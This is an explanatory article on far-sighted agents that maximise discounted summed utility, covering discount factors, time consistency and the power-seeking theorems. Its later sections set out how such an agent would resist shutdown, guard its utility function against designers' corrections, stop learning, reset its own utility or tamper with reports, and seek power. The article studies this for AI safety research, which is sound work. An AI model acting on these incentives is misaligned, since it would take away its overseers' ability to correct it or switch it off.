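# Far-sighted agents that maximise summed utility over the long run

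## What far-sighted agents and constant utility functions are

A far-sighted agent is a decision-maker that gives later moments nearly as much weight as the present one. The term is used in decision theory and in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Many agents in this literature also score every moment by the same standard and act to maximise the total. AI safety researchers study this combination because an agent that adds up utility over a long future may have reason to stay switched on and gather resources, almost regardless of what it assigns utility to. They disagree about how much follows from this and about whether any real system fits the description.

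### One agent, scored day by day

Suppose a laboratory builds an agent to discover facts, and the agent earns one unit of utility for each fact it discovers. The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses a similar agent in *The Shutdown Problem*. Time is divided into steps, which here are days. The *state* is the condition of the world at one step, including which facts the agent found that day, what instruments it has, and whether it is still running. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the agent does in each state, such as "read the archive while unread papers remain, otherwise run an experiment". The *utility function*, u, assigns each state a number, here the number of facts found that day.

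A complete run of states and actions is a *trajectory*, which Thornley abbreviates as a list of utilities. The list ⟨6, 2, shutdown⟩ stands for six facts on the first day, two on the second, and shutdown on the third. The agent's utility fell from six to two, but its utility function was constant over time, because each fact was worth one unit on both days. A utility function that changed might assign one unit to each fact until the end of June and nothing afterwards, or assign utility to facts one week and to deleted files the next.

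Most reinforcement learning theory assumes this constancy. In *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, Dewanto and Gallagher (2021) describe the standard model, the Markov decision process, which has the same reward function at every step and fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next. "Reward" there means the number that a training algorithm works with, whereas Thornley's utilities describe how far a trained agent achieves its goals at each step. The two can differ, but they are added up in the same way.

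### How much later days count

Let s₀ be the state in which today ends, s₁ the state in which tomorrow ends, and so on. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected value of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t}\, u(s_t)$$

where γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number from 0 to 1. Today's utility counts in full, tomorrow's is worth γ times as much, the next day's γ² times, and so on down. Turner (2019), in *Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power*, calls an agent far-sighted if its γ is close to 1. That was the first title of a paper better known for its theorems on power-seeking; later versions dropped "farsighted" from the title.

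The value of γ determines how much an agent will give up now for later gains. For example, an agent might find five facts a day with its present instrument, but be able to spend today building a better one, finding nothing today and six facts a day for ever after. Keeping the old instrument has a value of 5/(1−γ), and rebuilding has a value of 6γ/(1−γ), so the agent rebuilds if γ is above 5/6. An agent with γ = 0, usually called *myopic*, counts only today's facts, so it never rebuilds, however good the new instrument would be. At γ = 0.99, the agent would rebuild even if the work took eighteen days and it found no facts during that time.

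| γ per day | Effective horizon, 1/(1−γ) | Days for the weight to halve | Weight on a fact 100 days away | Longest rebuild the agent accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | about 7 | 0.00003 | 1 day |
| 0.99 | 100 days | about 69 | 0.37 | 18 days |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | about 693 | 0.90 | 182 days |

The *effective horizon* in the second column is the sum of all the weights, 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which comes to 1/(1−γ). *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) uses the term in this sense, where a steady loss, discounted for ever, adds up to the same amount as 1/(1−γ) periods of that loss without discounting. Periods beyond the horizon still count. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 days carry about 63% of the weight and all later days carry the other 37%. Some authors define the term differently. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps that hold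 all but a chosen fraction of the weight, so at γ = 0.99 the horizon is 69 steps if the fraction left out is a half, and 299 if it is a twentieth. A quoted horizon is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

A discount factor also means little unless we know how long a step lasts. Thornley points out that each action starts a new step, so the length of a step depends on how often the agent acts. OpenAI Five, which OpenAI trained to play the video game Dota 2 at professional level, had a discount factor that looks extreme. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives it as 1 − 1/6300, or about 0.99984. But sixteen steps took 2.1 seconds of game time, so 6,300 steps lasted only about 14 minutes. The average game lasts about 40 minutes, so at the start of such a game, a reward at the very end carried roughly a twentieth of the weight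 of an immediate one. If each step were a day, the same γ would give an effective horizon of more than 17 years.

Raising γ can change which policy is best, and raising it further can sometimes change it back. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two small environments in which the agent chooses between a left and a right branch. In the first, the agent prefers the left branch for γ below 0.5 and the right branch above it. In the second, it goes left when γ is very small, right for intermediate values, and left again when γ is very large. The effect of a higher γ therefore depends on which rewards the environment offers and when they arrive.

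The weights shrink by the same factor at every step to keep the agent's plans consistent. Under this geometric discounting, the relative weight of two future days stays the same as they draw nearer, so a plan that is best today is still best when the time comes to carry it out. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that other schedules, applied afresh from each new present, lead to inconsistent policies. For example, an agent that uses a simple form of hyperbolic discounting might give a day t steps away the weight 1/(1+t). If it can have either five facts on the tenth day from now or eight on the eleventh, today it prefers the eight (8/12 against 5/11). When the tenth day arrives, the five facts have a weight of 1 and the eight have a weight of ½, so the agent abandons its plan and takes the five (5 against 4), even though it has learned nothing new.

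Dewanto and Gallagher describe how a discount factor γ can represent the agent's probability of surviving each step, rather than impatience. An agent that values all days equally, but faces a 1% chance each day that something outside its control ends its run, ranks policies exactly as an agent with γ = 0.99 does. Its expected lifetime is 100 days, the same as the effective horizon. This reading requires that the agent cannot influence when its run ends. A single fixed γ describes the situation badly if the agent's own actions make termination more or less likely, which is the case that matters for arguments about shutdown.

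But γ often has no such meaning. Engineers also choose it to make learning more stable, or because an algorithm needs it to converge, and Dewanto and Gallagher call such a factor artificial. A high γ in a training algorithm is therefore weak evidence on its own about how much the trained system values the future.

### Adding up without discounting

Some agents don't discount because their task has an end. If the fact-discovering agent has a thirty-day assignment and counts every day equally, rebuilding on the first morning yields 174 facts (29 days at six a day), against 150 with the old instrument, so it rebuilds. With seven days left, rebuilding yields only one more fact, 36 against 35. With six left the two options tie, and with five left the agent should keep the old instrument. The best action depends on how many days remain, even though the utility function and the laboratory stay the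 same. Dewanto and Gallagher give the example of a basketball player, for whom a shot from beyond half court is the right choice only in the final seconds.

The end of the period an agent cares about can also move forward with time. An agent that each day counts only the next seven days always has seven days left. Both designs limit how far ahead the agent cares, but only the thirty-day agent reaches a point where nothing later matters to it.

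If there is no end date either, five facts a day and six facts a day both add up to infinity, so the totals can't rank the two policies, although six a day is plainly better. The sum may also never settle on a value. If the agent keeps gaining a unit one day and losing it the next, the running total alternates between 1 and 0 forever. So "maximise the whole sum of future utility" is an incomplete instruction for an agent that might run indefinitely.

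Discounting solves this problem by making the total finite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that bounded rewards and a γ below 1 are enough to guarantee this. If no day can bring more than M units, the discounted total can't exceed M/(1−γ). But someone has to choose γ, and the choice can determine which policy scores highest.

The *average-reward criterion* avoids that choice. It divides the total over T days by T and takes the limit as T grows, so it correctly ranks six facts a day above five. But as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) observe in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, the average ignores anything the agent gains in finite time. A rebuild that takes a thousand years is as good by this measure as one that takes a day, since both lead to a long-run average of six. The problem is worse for trajectories that end. If the agent shuts down for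 good and earns nothing more, its long-run average is zero whether it first found no facts or a million. Dewanto and Gallagher therefore note that the average cannot separate any policies in tasks that always terminate.

In 1962 the mathematician David Blackwell proposed a stricter standard. A policy is *Blackwell-optimal* if there is some value of γ such that the policy is best for that value and for every higher value short of 1. A one-day rebuild is better than a thousand-year rebuild for every γ between 0 and 1, so it ranks higher under Blackwell's standard, although the two have the same long-run average. If the only options are the thousand-year rebuild and keeping the old instrument for ever, the rebuild is Blackwell-optimal, because it is better once the effective horizon exceeds about 5,500 years. A Blackwell-optimal agent will therefore accept any finite delay for a permanent improvement,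 however small, but it won't delay longer than necessary. The standard also breaks some ties between equal totals. Two facts today and none afterwards give the same total as one today and one tomorrow, but the first option is better for every γ below 1.

A Blackwell-optimal policy always exists in a problem with finitely many states and actions. Grand-Clément and Petrik present a short proof. Fix a starting state and a policy that prescribes one action in each state. The policy's discounted value is then a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference in value between two such policies is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many values of γ. Because there are finitely many of these policies and starting states, there is some γ below 1 above which the policies' ranking no longer changes. Whichever policy is best above that point is Blackwell-optimal.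 It is also average-optimal, but the thousand-year rebuild shows that an average-optimal policy may not be Blackwell-optimal.

How close γ must be to 1 for an agent to count as far-sighted depends on the problem. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* notes that for every effective horizon, there is a task that needs a longer one. Similarly, Turner shows that for any γ below 1, rewards can be chosen so that the best policy still changes as γ moves closer to 1. An effective horizon of 100 days is long enough if the agent's best investment pays off in a week, but too short if it takes a decade.

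### Valuing the future, predicting it, and finishing long tasks

People use "long-term" for at least three properties of an agent, and only one of them is far-sightedness in the sense above. The discount factor concerns what the agent values. A separate property is how far ahead the agent works out the consequences of its actions. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, treats this as a basic dimension of agent design. Its examples range from a doctor who plans two stages, a test and then a treatment, to a controller that keeps a legged robot upright and has to plan to keep going forever.

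A system can have foresight without concern for the future, or the reverse. A climate model projects conditions decades ahead but has no preferences about them. An agent with γ = 0.999 that can calculate only three days ahead cares a good deal about next year, but can do little about it unless it has some rule of thumb to follow. Someone watching an agent might well misjudge whether it cares about the future, because an agent that neglects a distant payoff may be indifferent to it or may have failed to foresee it.

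The remaining sense is ability. A system's *task horizon* is how long a task it can complete, measured in the working time a human would need. A system that can carry out a month of engineering work can keep track of a plan and recover from errors, but it might give no weight to anything that happens after delivery. It might even do the work with γ = 0, if the score at each step already reflected how much that step contributed to the finished product.

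OpenAI Five's discount factor gave it an effective horizon of about 14 minutes, though it learned to play games that lasted an hour. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* reports that the training algorithm traced errors back through the network over only 16 steps at a time, or 2.1 seconds of play. An estimate of how far ahead the system valued outcomes would therefore have been wrong by a factor of about four if based on the length of its games, and by a factor of several hundred if based on the reach of its training updates.

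## When a goal is roughly the same utility added up at every step

The fact-discovering agent fits the summed formula because its goal is a count, and a total count is the sum of the counts at each step. Most goals aren't counts, and a sum of one fixed utility function may not reproduce an agent's ranking of possible futures. Economists and computer scientists have worked out what conditions a ranking must meet for such a sum to reproduce it.

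### Conditions on preferences

The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in 1937, though his main concern was how to measure utility, according to *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, a reappraisal of his paper. The sum became the standard model despite some odd consequences. Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *General Time Consistent Discounting*, point out that it cannot favour a steady life over one with ups and downs and the same total. In its usual economic form, each day's utility depends only on that day's consumption, so a person who prefers pizza to Chinese food on one evening must prefer it every evening, however often they have eaten it recently.

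Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, was the first to derive discounted utility from conditions on preferences. Traeger (2012), in *Once Upon a Time Preference*, adapts the conditions to an agent with a finite horizon. One condition, *separability*, requires that if two plans both yield six facts on Wednesday, the better plan stays better when both are changed to yield none that day. Separability gives a sum, but the utility function may differ from day to day. Another condition, *stationarity*, relates these functions by requiring that two plans keep their order when the same extra day is added in front of both. If the agent prefers ⟨2, 9⟩ to ⟨5, 5⟩, it must also prefer ⟨6, 2, 9⟩ to ⟨6, 5, 5⟩.

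Under stationarity, the utility functions for days two, three and so on must rank the delayed plans as the functions for days one, two and so on rank the originals. Two sums that rank all plans alike can differ only by a common multiplier and by added constants. So each day's function is the previous day's function times a fixed number, called the discount factor. The sum therefore applies one function u, called a *stationary utility*, to every day, with a weight that shrinks over time if the discount factor is below 1. Traeger notes that over a finite horizon the factor could also be 1 or more. Koopmans showed that over an infinite future, simple postulates of this kind imply impatience, at least for broad classes of plans.

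These conditions concern outcomes that the agent is sure of. For uncertain outcomes, *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) starts from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's four axioms of expected-utility theory. An agent that satisfies them acts as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. But that function scores whole trajectories, and the scores of different trajectories might be unrelated.

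Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh first add an axiom of *memorylessness*, which requires that the agent can ignore how it reached its present state when it compares futures that start there. This is not enough to produce a sum. It gives

$$U(\text{step, then rest}) = r + m\,U(\text{rest})$$

where the reward r and the positive multiplier m both depend on the step. For example, an agent might value everything it discovers half as much once it has falsified a result, so falsifying has m = ½. Afterwards its best plan is the same as it would have been, because halving every option doesn't reorder them. Beforehand, though, it will give up facts to avoid falsifying anything. If m equals γ at every step, the formula becomes the ordinary discounted sum.

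To get a plain sum, with m = 1 throughout, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh strengthen memorylessness to an axiom of *additivity*. Suppose a coin toss decides what the agent finds on Monday and Tuesday. In one arrangement, heads brings six facts on each day and tails brings none. In another, heads brings six facts on Monday only, and tails brings six on Tuesday only. Both arrangements yield six facts on average, and additivity requires the agent to be indifferent between them. Many people would pay something to avoid the risk of finding nothing at all. Traeger observes that the usual axioms of rational choice don't exclude this aversion, and that people seem to have it. Additivity therefore restricts what an agent can want, and an agent can violate it without being irrational. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh reintroduce discounting as a chance that the run ends at each step, which is the survival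 interpretation that Dewanto and Gallagher also give.

### Goals that fit and goals that don't

*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) gives an example of preferences that look reasonable but that no fixed discount factor can represent. An agent walks along a cliff forever, on a high, middle or low path. It can jump down one level at a time but can't climb back up. The middle column below lists the utilities Pitis stipulates. The last column lists the utilities given by a discounted sum with γ = 0.9 once its rewards match the other five courses.

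| Course | Stipulated utility | Discounted sum, γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Low path for ever | 100 | 100 |
| Middle path, down at once | 80 | 80 |
| Middle path for one step, then down | 70 | 70 |
| High path, down twice at once | 70 | 70 |
| High path for one step, then down twice | 60 | 60 |
| High path for ever | 50 | −30 |
| Middle path for ever | 0 | −20 |

The sum ranks the last two rows in the wrong order, and it would do so for any γ below 1. Waiting one step on the middle path lowers the value from 80 to 70, so a step there must have a reward of 70 − 80γ. By the same reasoning, a step on the high path must have a reward of 60 − 70γ. The middle reward is larger by 10(1−γ), so staying on the middle path for ever is always worth exactly 10 more than staying on the high path for ever, whereas Pitis stipulated that it should be worth 50 less.

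A single γ makes the loss from further delay shrink at the same rate everywhere, but in this example it shrinks quickly on the high path and slowly on the middle one. Pitis derives a more general formula from seven axioms, in which the discount factor can depend on the state and the action. With a factor of 0.5 for each step along the high path and 0.875 along the middle path, the formula fits all the stipulated utilities. The factor can exceed 1 in places, as long as the future is still discounted in the long run.

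Pitis also proves that for any γ below 1 there is an ordinary discounted model that has the same best policy and gives it the right value. In the cliff example, the model with γ = 0.9 correctly sends the agent down at once. But an agent using this model would choose wrongly if its only options were staying high and staying in the middle. A sum that makes a given policy optimal is easy to find. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that it is enough to give a reward of +1 for each action that matches the policy and −1 for every other action. So if an agent behaves like a maximiser of some sum, we learn very little about what it wants. The axioms are demanding because they cover the whole ranking, including options the agent would never choose.

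More familiar goals differ in how much the state has to record before they can be written as a sum of utilities. For "keep producing facts", the day's count is enough. For "finish the survey by Friday", the state has to include the date and whether the survey is finished. The utility function then gives 1 to the day the agent finishes, if that is no later than Friday, and 0 to every other day. This is formally the same function at each step, but at most one term of the sum is nonzero, and nothing that happens after Friday affects the total. For "keep your promises", the state has to include a list of promises, because handing over an instrument on Thursday may be worth a great deal or nothing, depending on what the agent promised on Monday.

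A goal of avoiding repetition works the same way. Lattimore and Hutter describe a diner who gets 1.0 from pizza and 0.8 from Chinese food, but only 0.7 and 0.5 if the previous dinner was the same dish. Alternating gives an average of 0.9, whereas pizza every night gives 0.7 after the first evening. If utility depends only on tonight's dish, eating pizza every night maximises the sum. If the state also includes last night's dish, alternating does.

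Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh suggest adding information about the past to the state when a goal depends on the past. But if the state contains the agent's entire history, no state ever occurs twice, so a "constant" utility function can assign any number to each day. Calling an agent's utility stationary is therefore informative only if we describe its states coarsely enough for them to recur.

### How much the utility can vary

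Real goals will rarely fit exactly, so it helps to know how much a small misfit matters. Suppose that at step t the agent really applies a utility function vₜ, which differs from a fixed function u by at most ε in every state. For any one policy π, the two discounted totals can differ by at most the sum of the discounted gaps:

$$|V_v(\pi) - V_u(\pi)| \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\varepsilon = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

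By the agent's real standard, v, the policy that is optimal for u loses at most 2ε/(1−γ) compared with the policy that is optimal for v. Scoring the v-optimal policy by u instead of v lowers its total by at most ε/(1−γ). The u-optimal policy scores at least as high by u, and switching back to v lowers its total by at most ε/(1−γ). Multiplying by 1−γ turns the total into a weighted average per step, so the loss is at most 2ε per step for any γ.

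Drift behaves differently. Suppose the gap is zero at the start and can grow by ε with each step, so that it is at most tε at step t. We can treat this as a new gap of ε that opens at every step and never closes. The gap that opens at step k contributes εγᵏ/(1−γ), and adding these up from k = 1 gives εγ/(1−γ)². The same comparison of policies then doubles it:

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{2\varepsilon\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

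Per step, this is 2εγ/(1−γ), or nearly 2ε times the effective horizon. The table compares a steady gap of a tenth of a fact with a gap that grows by a thousandth of a fact each day.

| γ per day | Steady gap of 0.1: most the agent loses in total | Per day | Gap growing by 0.001 a day: most the agent loses in total | Per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 facts | 0.2 | 0.18 facts | 0.018 |
| 0.99 | 20 facts | 0.2 | 19.8 facts | 0.198 |
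| 0.999 | 200 facts | 0.2 | 1,998 facts | 1.998 |

The drift hardly matters at γ = 0.9, but at γ = 0.999 an agent that finds six facts a day could lose a third of its output because of it. Slow drift therefore matters most for far-sighted agents. For them, "roughly the same utility" has to mean roughly the same over the whole effective horizon, not just from one day to the next.

These are worst cases, though an agent's loss can reach the steady bound. If two options tie under u, and v rates one ε higher and the other ε lower, an agent that follows u may pick the wrong one every day. But a large gap sometimes causes no loss. For example, adding five units to every state's utility leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, unless the agent's choices affect how long the run lasts. Likewise, a policy that is optimal for v loses at most the same amount when scored by u.

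### Scheduled changes, replacements and time consistency

A utility function can change over time in two different ways. Suppose a laboratory wants facts until the end of June and catalogue entries from July onwards. It could build this schedule into the agent from the start. The agent would spend part of June preparing tools for the catalogue, because it would already value July's entries. Or the laboratory could build an agent that values only facts and install a new utility function on the first of July. This agent would have no reason to prepare for cataloguing. It might spend June working on an instrument for gathering facts in August, then abandon the project when its utility function changed.

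On any given day, both agents score the world by the same function. But the scheduled agent has a single goal that depends on the date, and its utility is stationary if the state includes the date. The agent whose goal is replaced has two conflicting goals, one after the other.

The bounds above assume that the agent follows one schedule throughout. They weaken if the agent replans each day using that day's utility function, even if every one of those functions stays within ε of u. Each day it might choose an action that is 2ε/(1−γ) worse by u than the best available, and these losses can add up to 2ε/(1−γ)². With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, that is 2,000 facts. An agent that finds six facts a day can lose at most 600, so in this case the bound does not rule out losing all of them.

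An agent is *time-consistent* if its best plan stays best as time passes, unlike that of the hyperbolic agent, which planned to take eight facts and then took five. Let dᵏₜ be the weight that the agent gives to day t when it plans on day k. Lattimore and Hutter prove that the agent is time-consistent in every environment if and only if, for each k, there is a positive number αₖ such that

$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \quad \text{for all } t \ge k$$

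The agent may rescale all its remaining weights together but may not change their proportions. If the relative weight of two days changed, someone could offer the agent a choice between a reward of 1 on the later day and a smaller reward on the earlier day, with the smaller reward set between the old and new ratios of the later day's weight to the earlier day's. The agent would then plan to take one reward but end up taking the other.

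Geometric discounting passes this test, and so does the thirty-day assignment, because its end date is fixed. An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails it, sometimes badly. Lattimore and Hutter describe an environment in which the agent can collect ½ now, ⅔ at the next step, ¾ at the one after, and so on, but can collect only once. An agent that counts only the present step and the next always prefers to wait one more step, so it never collects anything. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 collects ¾ at the third step.

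Time consistency doesn't require a constant γ. An agent that gives day t a weight of 1/t², counted from a fixed starting date, looks further ahead as it gets older but never revises a plan. In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) train agents with other forms of discounting. They also count the weights from the start of the run, and they let the policy depend on the time elapsed. Their agents scored higher at option trading and in a simulated lunar landing than agents trained with an earlier method that ignored elapsed time.

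Time consistency also differs from Koopmans's stationarity, which concerns plans that the agent delays by a day. The thirty-day agent is time-consistent but violates stationarity, because a delay can push part of a plan past the deadline.

Small inconsistencies do limited damage. Lattimore and Hutter show that the loss, measured by the agent's original weights, can't exceed the sum of the differences between each day's weights and the next day's. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an agent with γ = 0.99 always ignores rewards more than a fixed number of days ahead. With a limit of 100 days, the bound is about 23 out of a possible 63. With a limit of 1,000 days, it is about 0.004.

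### Why an agent might protect its utility function

An agent that knows its preferences will change can take precautions. Lattimore and Hutter give the example of a recovering alcoholic who pours the drink away in the morning because he knows he will be short-sighted in the evening. An agent that values facts but expects to value catalogue entries tomorrow is in a similar position. Tomorrow it will pick the policy that is best for catalogue entries. That policy can be no better for facts than the one it would otherwise have followed, and is probably much worse. So if the agent judges tomorrow by today's utility function, it has a reason to prevent the change. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would have a drive to preserve its goals.

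Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, tested the argument mathematically and found that it depends on how the agent evaluates its future. In their model, each action does something in the world and also selects the agent's next policy or next utility function, with no limit on what the agent can select. They compare three kinds of agent:

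- A *realistic* agent scores the future by its present utility function, and it predicts that its modified self will act on whatever policy or utility function it has by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that every policy such an agent adopts remains optimal by its original utility function. It may rewrite itself to run faster, for example, but it won't change what it pursues.
- A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step by the utility function that it will have at that step. Its best move is to install a function that gives every situation the maximum score of 1. At γ = 0.99 this guarantees a total of 100, the highest possible, whatever happens in the world.
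- An *ignorant* agent scores the future by its present utility function but predicts its later actions as if no modification could affect them. It is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone, so it might damage its goals by accident.

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with a chess program that finds a bug through which it can reset its own utility function. A hedonistic program sets its utility to 1 and stops trying to win, while a realistic one leaves the function alone because changing it would make its future self play worse. But the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so a realistic agent might still tamper with the chessboard program to make it report false wins.

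The proof also assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do, and that the world doesn't react to the modification itself. If the laboratory offered the agent a much better instrument in exchange for adopting a slightly different utility function, accepting might lead to a better result by the agent's current utility function.

How much an agent would give up to keep its utility function depends on the size of the change and on γ. Suppose a new function will replace the current one tomorrow, and the two differ by at most ε = 0.1 facts in any state. Preventing the change is then worth at most 2εγ/(1−γ), by the argument for the steady bound. At γ = 0.99 this is 19.8 facts, or a little over three days' work at six facts a day. If the new function ignored facts altogether, the agent could lose up to 594 facts. At γ = 0.9 the two figures are 1.8 and 54, and for a myopic agent both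 are zero.

Keeping the original goal is an advantage only if that goal was right. Everitt and colleagues warn that a realistic agent will resist when its designers try to correct a mistake in its utility function. If the designers intended the function to change as the agent learned more about what they wanted, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning. It may also stop exploring, even when its picture of the world is wrong, because exploration usually lowers the utility it currently expects.

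## Why a far-sighted maximiser has reason to avoid shutdown

At γ = 0.99, the fact-discovering agent could lose up to 594 facts if the laboratory gave it a utility function that ignored facts. It would lose just as much if it were switched off tonight, because it would find nothing on any later day. In general, an agent that would receive r at every step loses γr/(1−γ) if it shuts down after the present step. At six facts a day and γ = 0.999, the loss is 5,994 facts.

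### The informal argument

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have certain tendencies unless their designers explicitly counteracted them. He opens with the seemingly harmless example of a chess-playing robot and predicts that, without special precautions, it will resist attempts to turn it off. The robot doesn't need to fear death to do this, because it can't win games while it is off.

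Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent whose final goal extends some way into the future has, in many scenarios, a reason to try to stay around, even if it places no value on its own survival. If it is still around later, it can act then to make the goal more likely to be achieved. The same reasoning applies to an agent that counts the grains of sand on a beach and to one that calculates the digits of pi.

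Bostrom calls the wider claim the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that certain intermediate goals would help across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. For example, people file their tax returns to avoid trouble that would get in the way of their other goals, but nobody would say they have a drive to do so.

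Bostrom claims only that agents would care about survival to some degree and under a fairly wide range of conditions. The summed formula makes some of these conditions explicit. For example, the agent must still have something to gain. The agent with a thirty-day assignment loses nothing by shutting down on its last evening, but it would lose six facts by shutting down one evening earlier.

The agent's own operation must also affect the total. If its utility function counts facts discovered by anyone, and an equally good replacement takes over, shutdown doesn't lower the total. Bostrom similarly argues that software agents able to copy themselves may have little reason to preserve any particular copy, as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

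The argument also depends on where zero lies on the utility scale. We have assumed that a day in operation is worth 6 units and a day of shutdown is worth 0. If the laboratory subtracted 7 units from the utility of each day in operation, each would be worth −1, and the agent would do best to shut down at once.

### Power as average achievable value

The phrase "almost any goal" is hard to assess without a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) provide one in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They fix an environment with finitely many states, vary the reward function, and ask which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

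Their main example has eight states. From the start, the agent moves to shutdown, to a left-hand region or to a right-hand region, and it can never come back. Shutdown leads only to itself. Each region has an entry state and, beyond it, a lower and an upper state. On the right, the agent can stay in either of these or switch between them. On the left, it can stay in the lower state, but it has to return there after each visit to the upper one.

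Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve goals from there. For each reward function R, let V\*(s, γ) be the highest discounted total that any policy can achieve starting from state s. Power is then an average over reward functions:

$$\text{Power}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can no longer affect that reward. The weights on all later steps add up to γ/(1−γ), so the factor in front turns the remaining total into a weighted average of the later rewards. The next table gives the results when each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

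| State | What the agent can do from there | Power | Power at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Lower left | Stay, or alternate with the upper state | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1+γ) | 0.58 |
| Lower right | Stay, or move to the upper state and stay there | 2/3 | 0.67 |

In shutdown the agent gets the same random reward at every step, which averages a half. On the right it can choose the larger of two such rewards, which averages two thirds. On the left it can also aim for the larger of two, but if that reward is in the upper state, the agent can collect it only every other step.

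Shutdown has its own reward here, like any other state, so Turner and colleagues don't need Omohundro's and Bostrom's premise that an agent gains nothing more once it is off. The average includes some reward functions that give shutdown a very high reward. Shutdown has low power only because it leaves the agent with a single option.

### The symmetry argument

The figures in the table depend on how we draw the rewards, and a different distribution could favour the left-hand region or shutdown. Turner and colleagues avoid this dependence by rearranging rewards. They start with any reward function under which going left is strictly better than going right, and swap the rewards of the matching states in the two regions. The agent can then do on the right whatever it could do on the left, for the same rewards, so going right is strictly better. Every reward function that favours left therefore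 has a counterpart that favours right.

Some reward functions that favour right have no partner that favours left. Suppose both upper states have a reward of 1 and all other states have 0. The agent can collect 1 at every step once it gets there on the right, but only at every other step on the left, so this reward function favours right. Swapping the two regions leaves it unchanged, so it has no partner that favours left.

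Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a reward function its *orbit*. They say that an action tends to be optimal compared with another if, in every orbit, at least as many rearrangements favour it as favour the other. If one state has a reward of 1 and the rest have 0, the orbit has eight members, one for each place the reward could be. Going left is best in three, going right in three and shutdown in one. In the eighth, the reward is in the starting state, which the agent can never revisit, so all three actions are equally good.

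### What happens as γ approaches 1

The comparison between left and right holds for every γ. Turner and colleagues derive shutdown avoidance from a separate result, which uses the average-reward criterion, under which only the agent's long-run behaviour matters. They prove that for any single state where the agent could stay for ever, most reward functions favour ending up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through such a state, as a robot might pause in the middle of a room on its way to the door. But an agent can't leave shutdown, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter.

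Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, reconstructs the model in plainer terms but extends the first result to shutdown. He claims that going left tends to be optimal compared with shutting down at every γ. The eight-state example contradicts this. Suppose six states have a reward of 1 and two have 0, which allows 28 arrangements. For any γ strictly between 0 and 1, there are 11 arrangements in which shutdown is a best action and going left isn't, and 5 in which going left is and shutdown isn't. This is because going left earns the full reward only if both the entry state and the lower state have a reward of 1, whereas shutdown needs only one state with a reward of 1. Under the average-reward criterion, the entry state's reward doesn't matter, and each action is best without the other in 6 arrangements.

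Staying on by either route is still optimal more often than shutdown here. In 7 of the 28 arrangements only staying on is optimal, and in 2 only shutdown is.

If rewards are independent and uniform, how often shutdown is optimal depends on how far ahead the agent looks. As γ approaches 0, the agent cares only about the next state. It has three to choose from, so shutdown is best for a third of reward functions. Under the average-reward criterion, the share falls to about 24%, because the agent compares shutdown with everything it could settle into later.

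The gap widens in larger environments. If each region had 500 states in which the agent could stay, shutdown would still be best for a third of reward functions as γ approaches 0, but for only about one in 1,000 under the average-reward criterion. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can reach thousands of different long-run patterns of play, so survival is best for most reward functions, including many unrelated to the game's score.

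Having more power doesn't always make an action more likely to be optimal. In another of their examples, one path gives access to three final states and a second path leads more directly to two of them. The first path has more power, 3/4 compared with 2/3. But with random rewards and γ close to 1, the first path is optimal only a third of the time, because an agent that wants either of the two states that both paths reach takes the direct path.

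### What the theorems leave open

The shutdown result holds exactly only for the average-reward criterion. Turner and colleagues show that power changes continuously as γ approaches 1, but they leave to future work whether the same is true of optimal actions. Blackwell optimality gives a partial answer. Blackwell-optimal policies are also average-optimal, so a sufficiently far-sighted agent will avoid shutdown whenever no average-optimal policy enters it. How far-sighted the agent must be depends on the reward function.

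Turner and colleagues also conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They present this as an extrapolation without proving it, and Thorstad notes that they offer no extended argument for it. Their environments contain no other agents with goals of their own, so the theorems don't show whom the agent would harm by keeping its options open.

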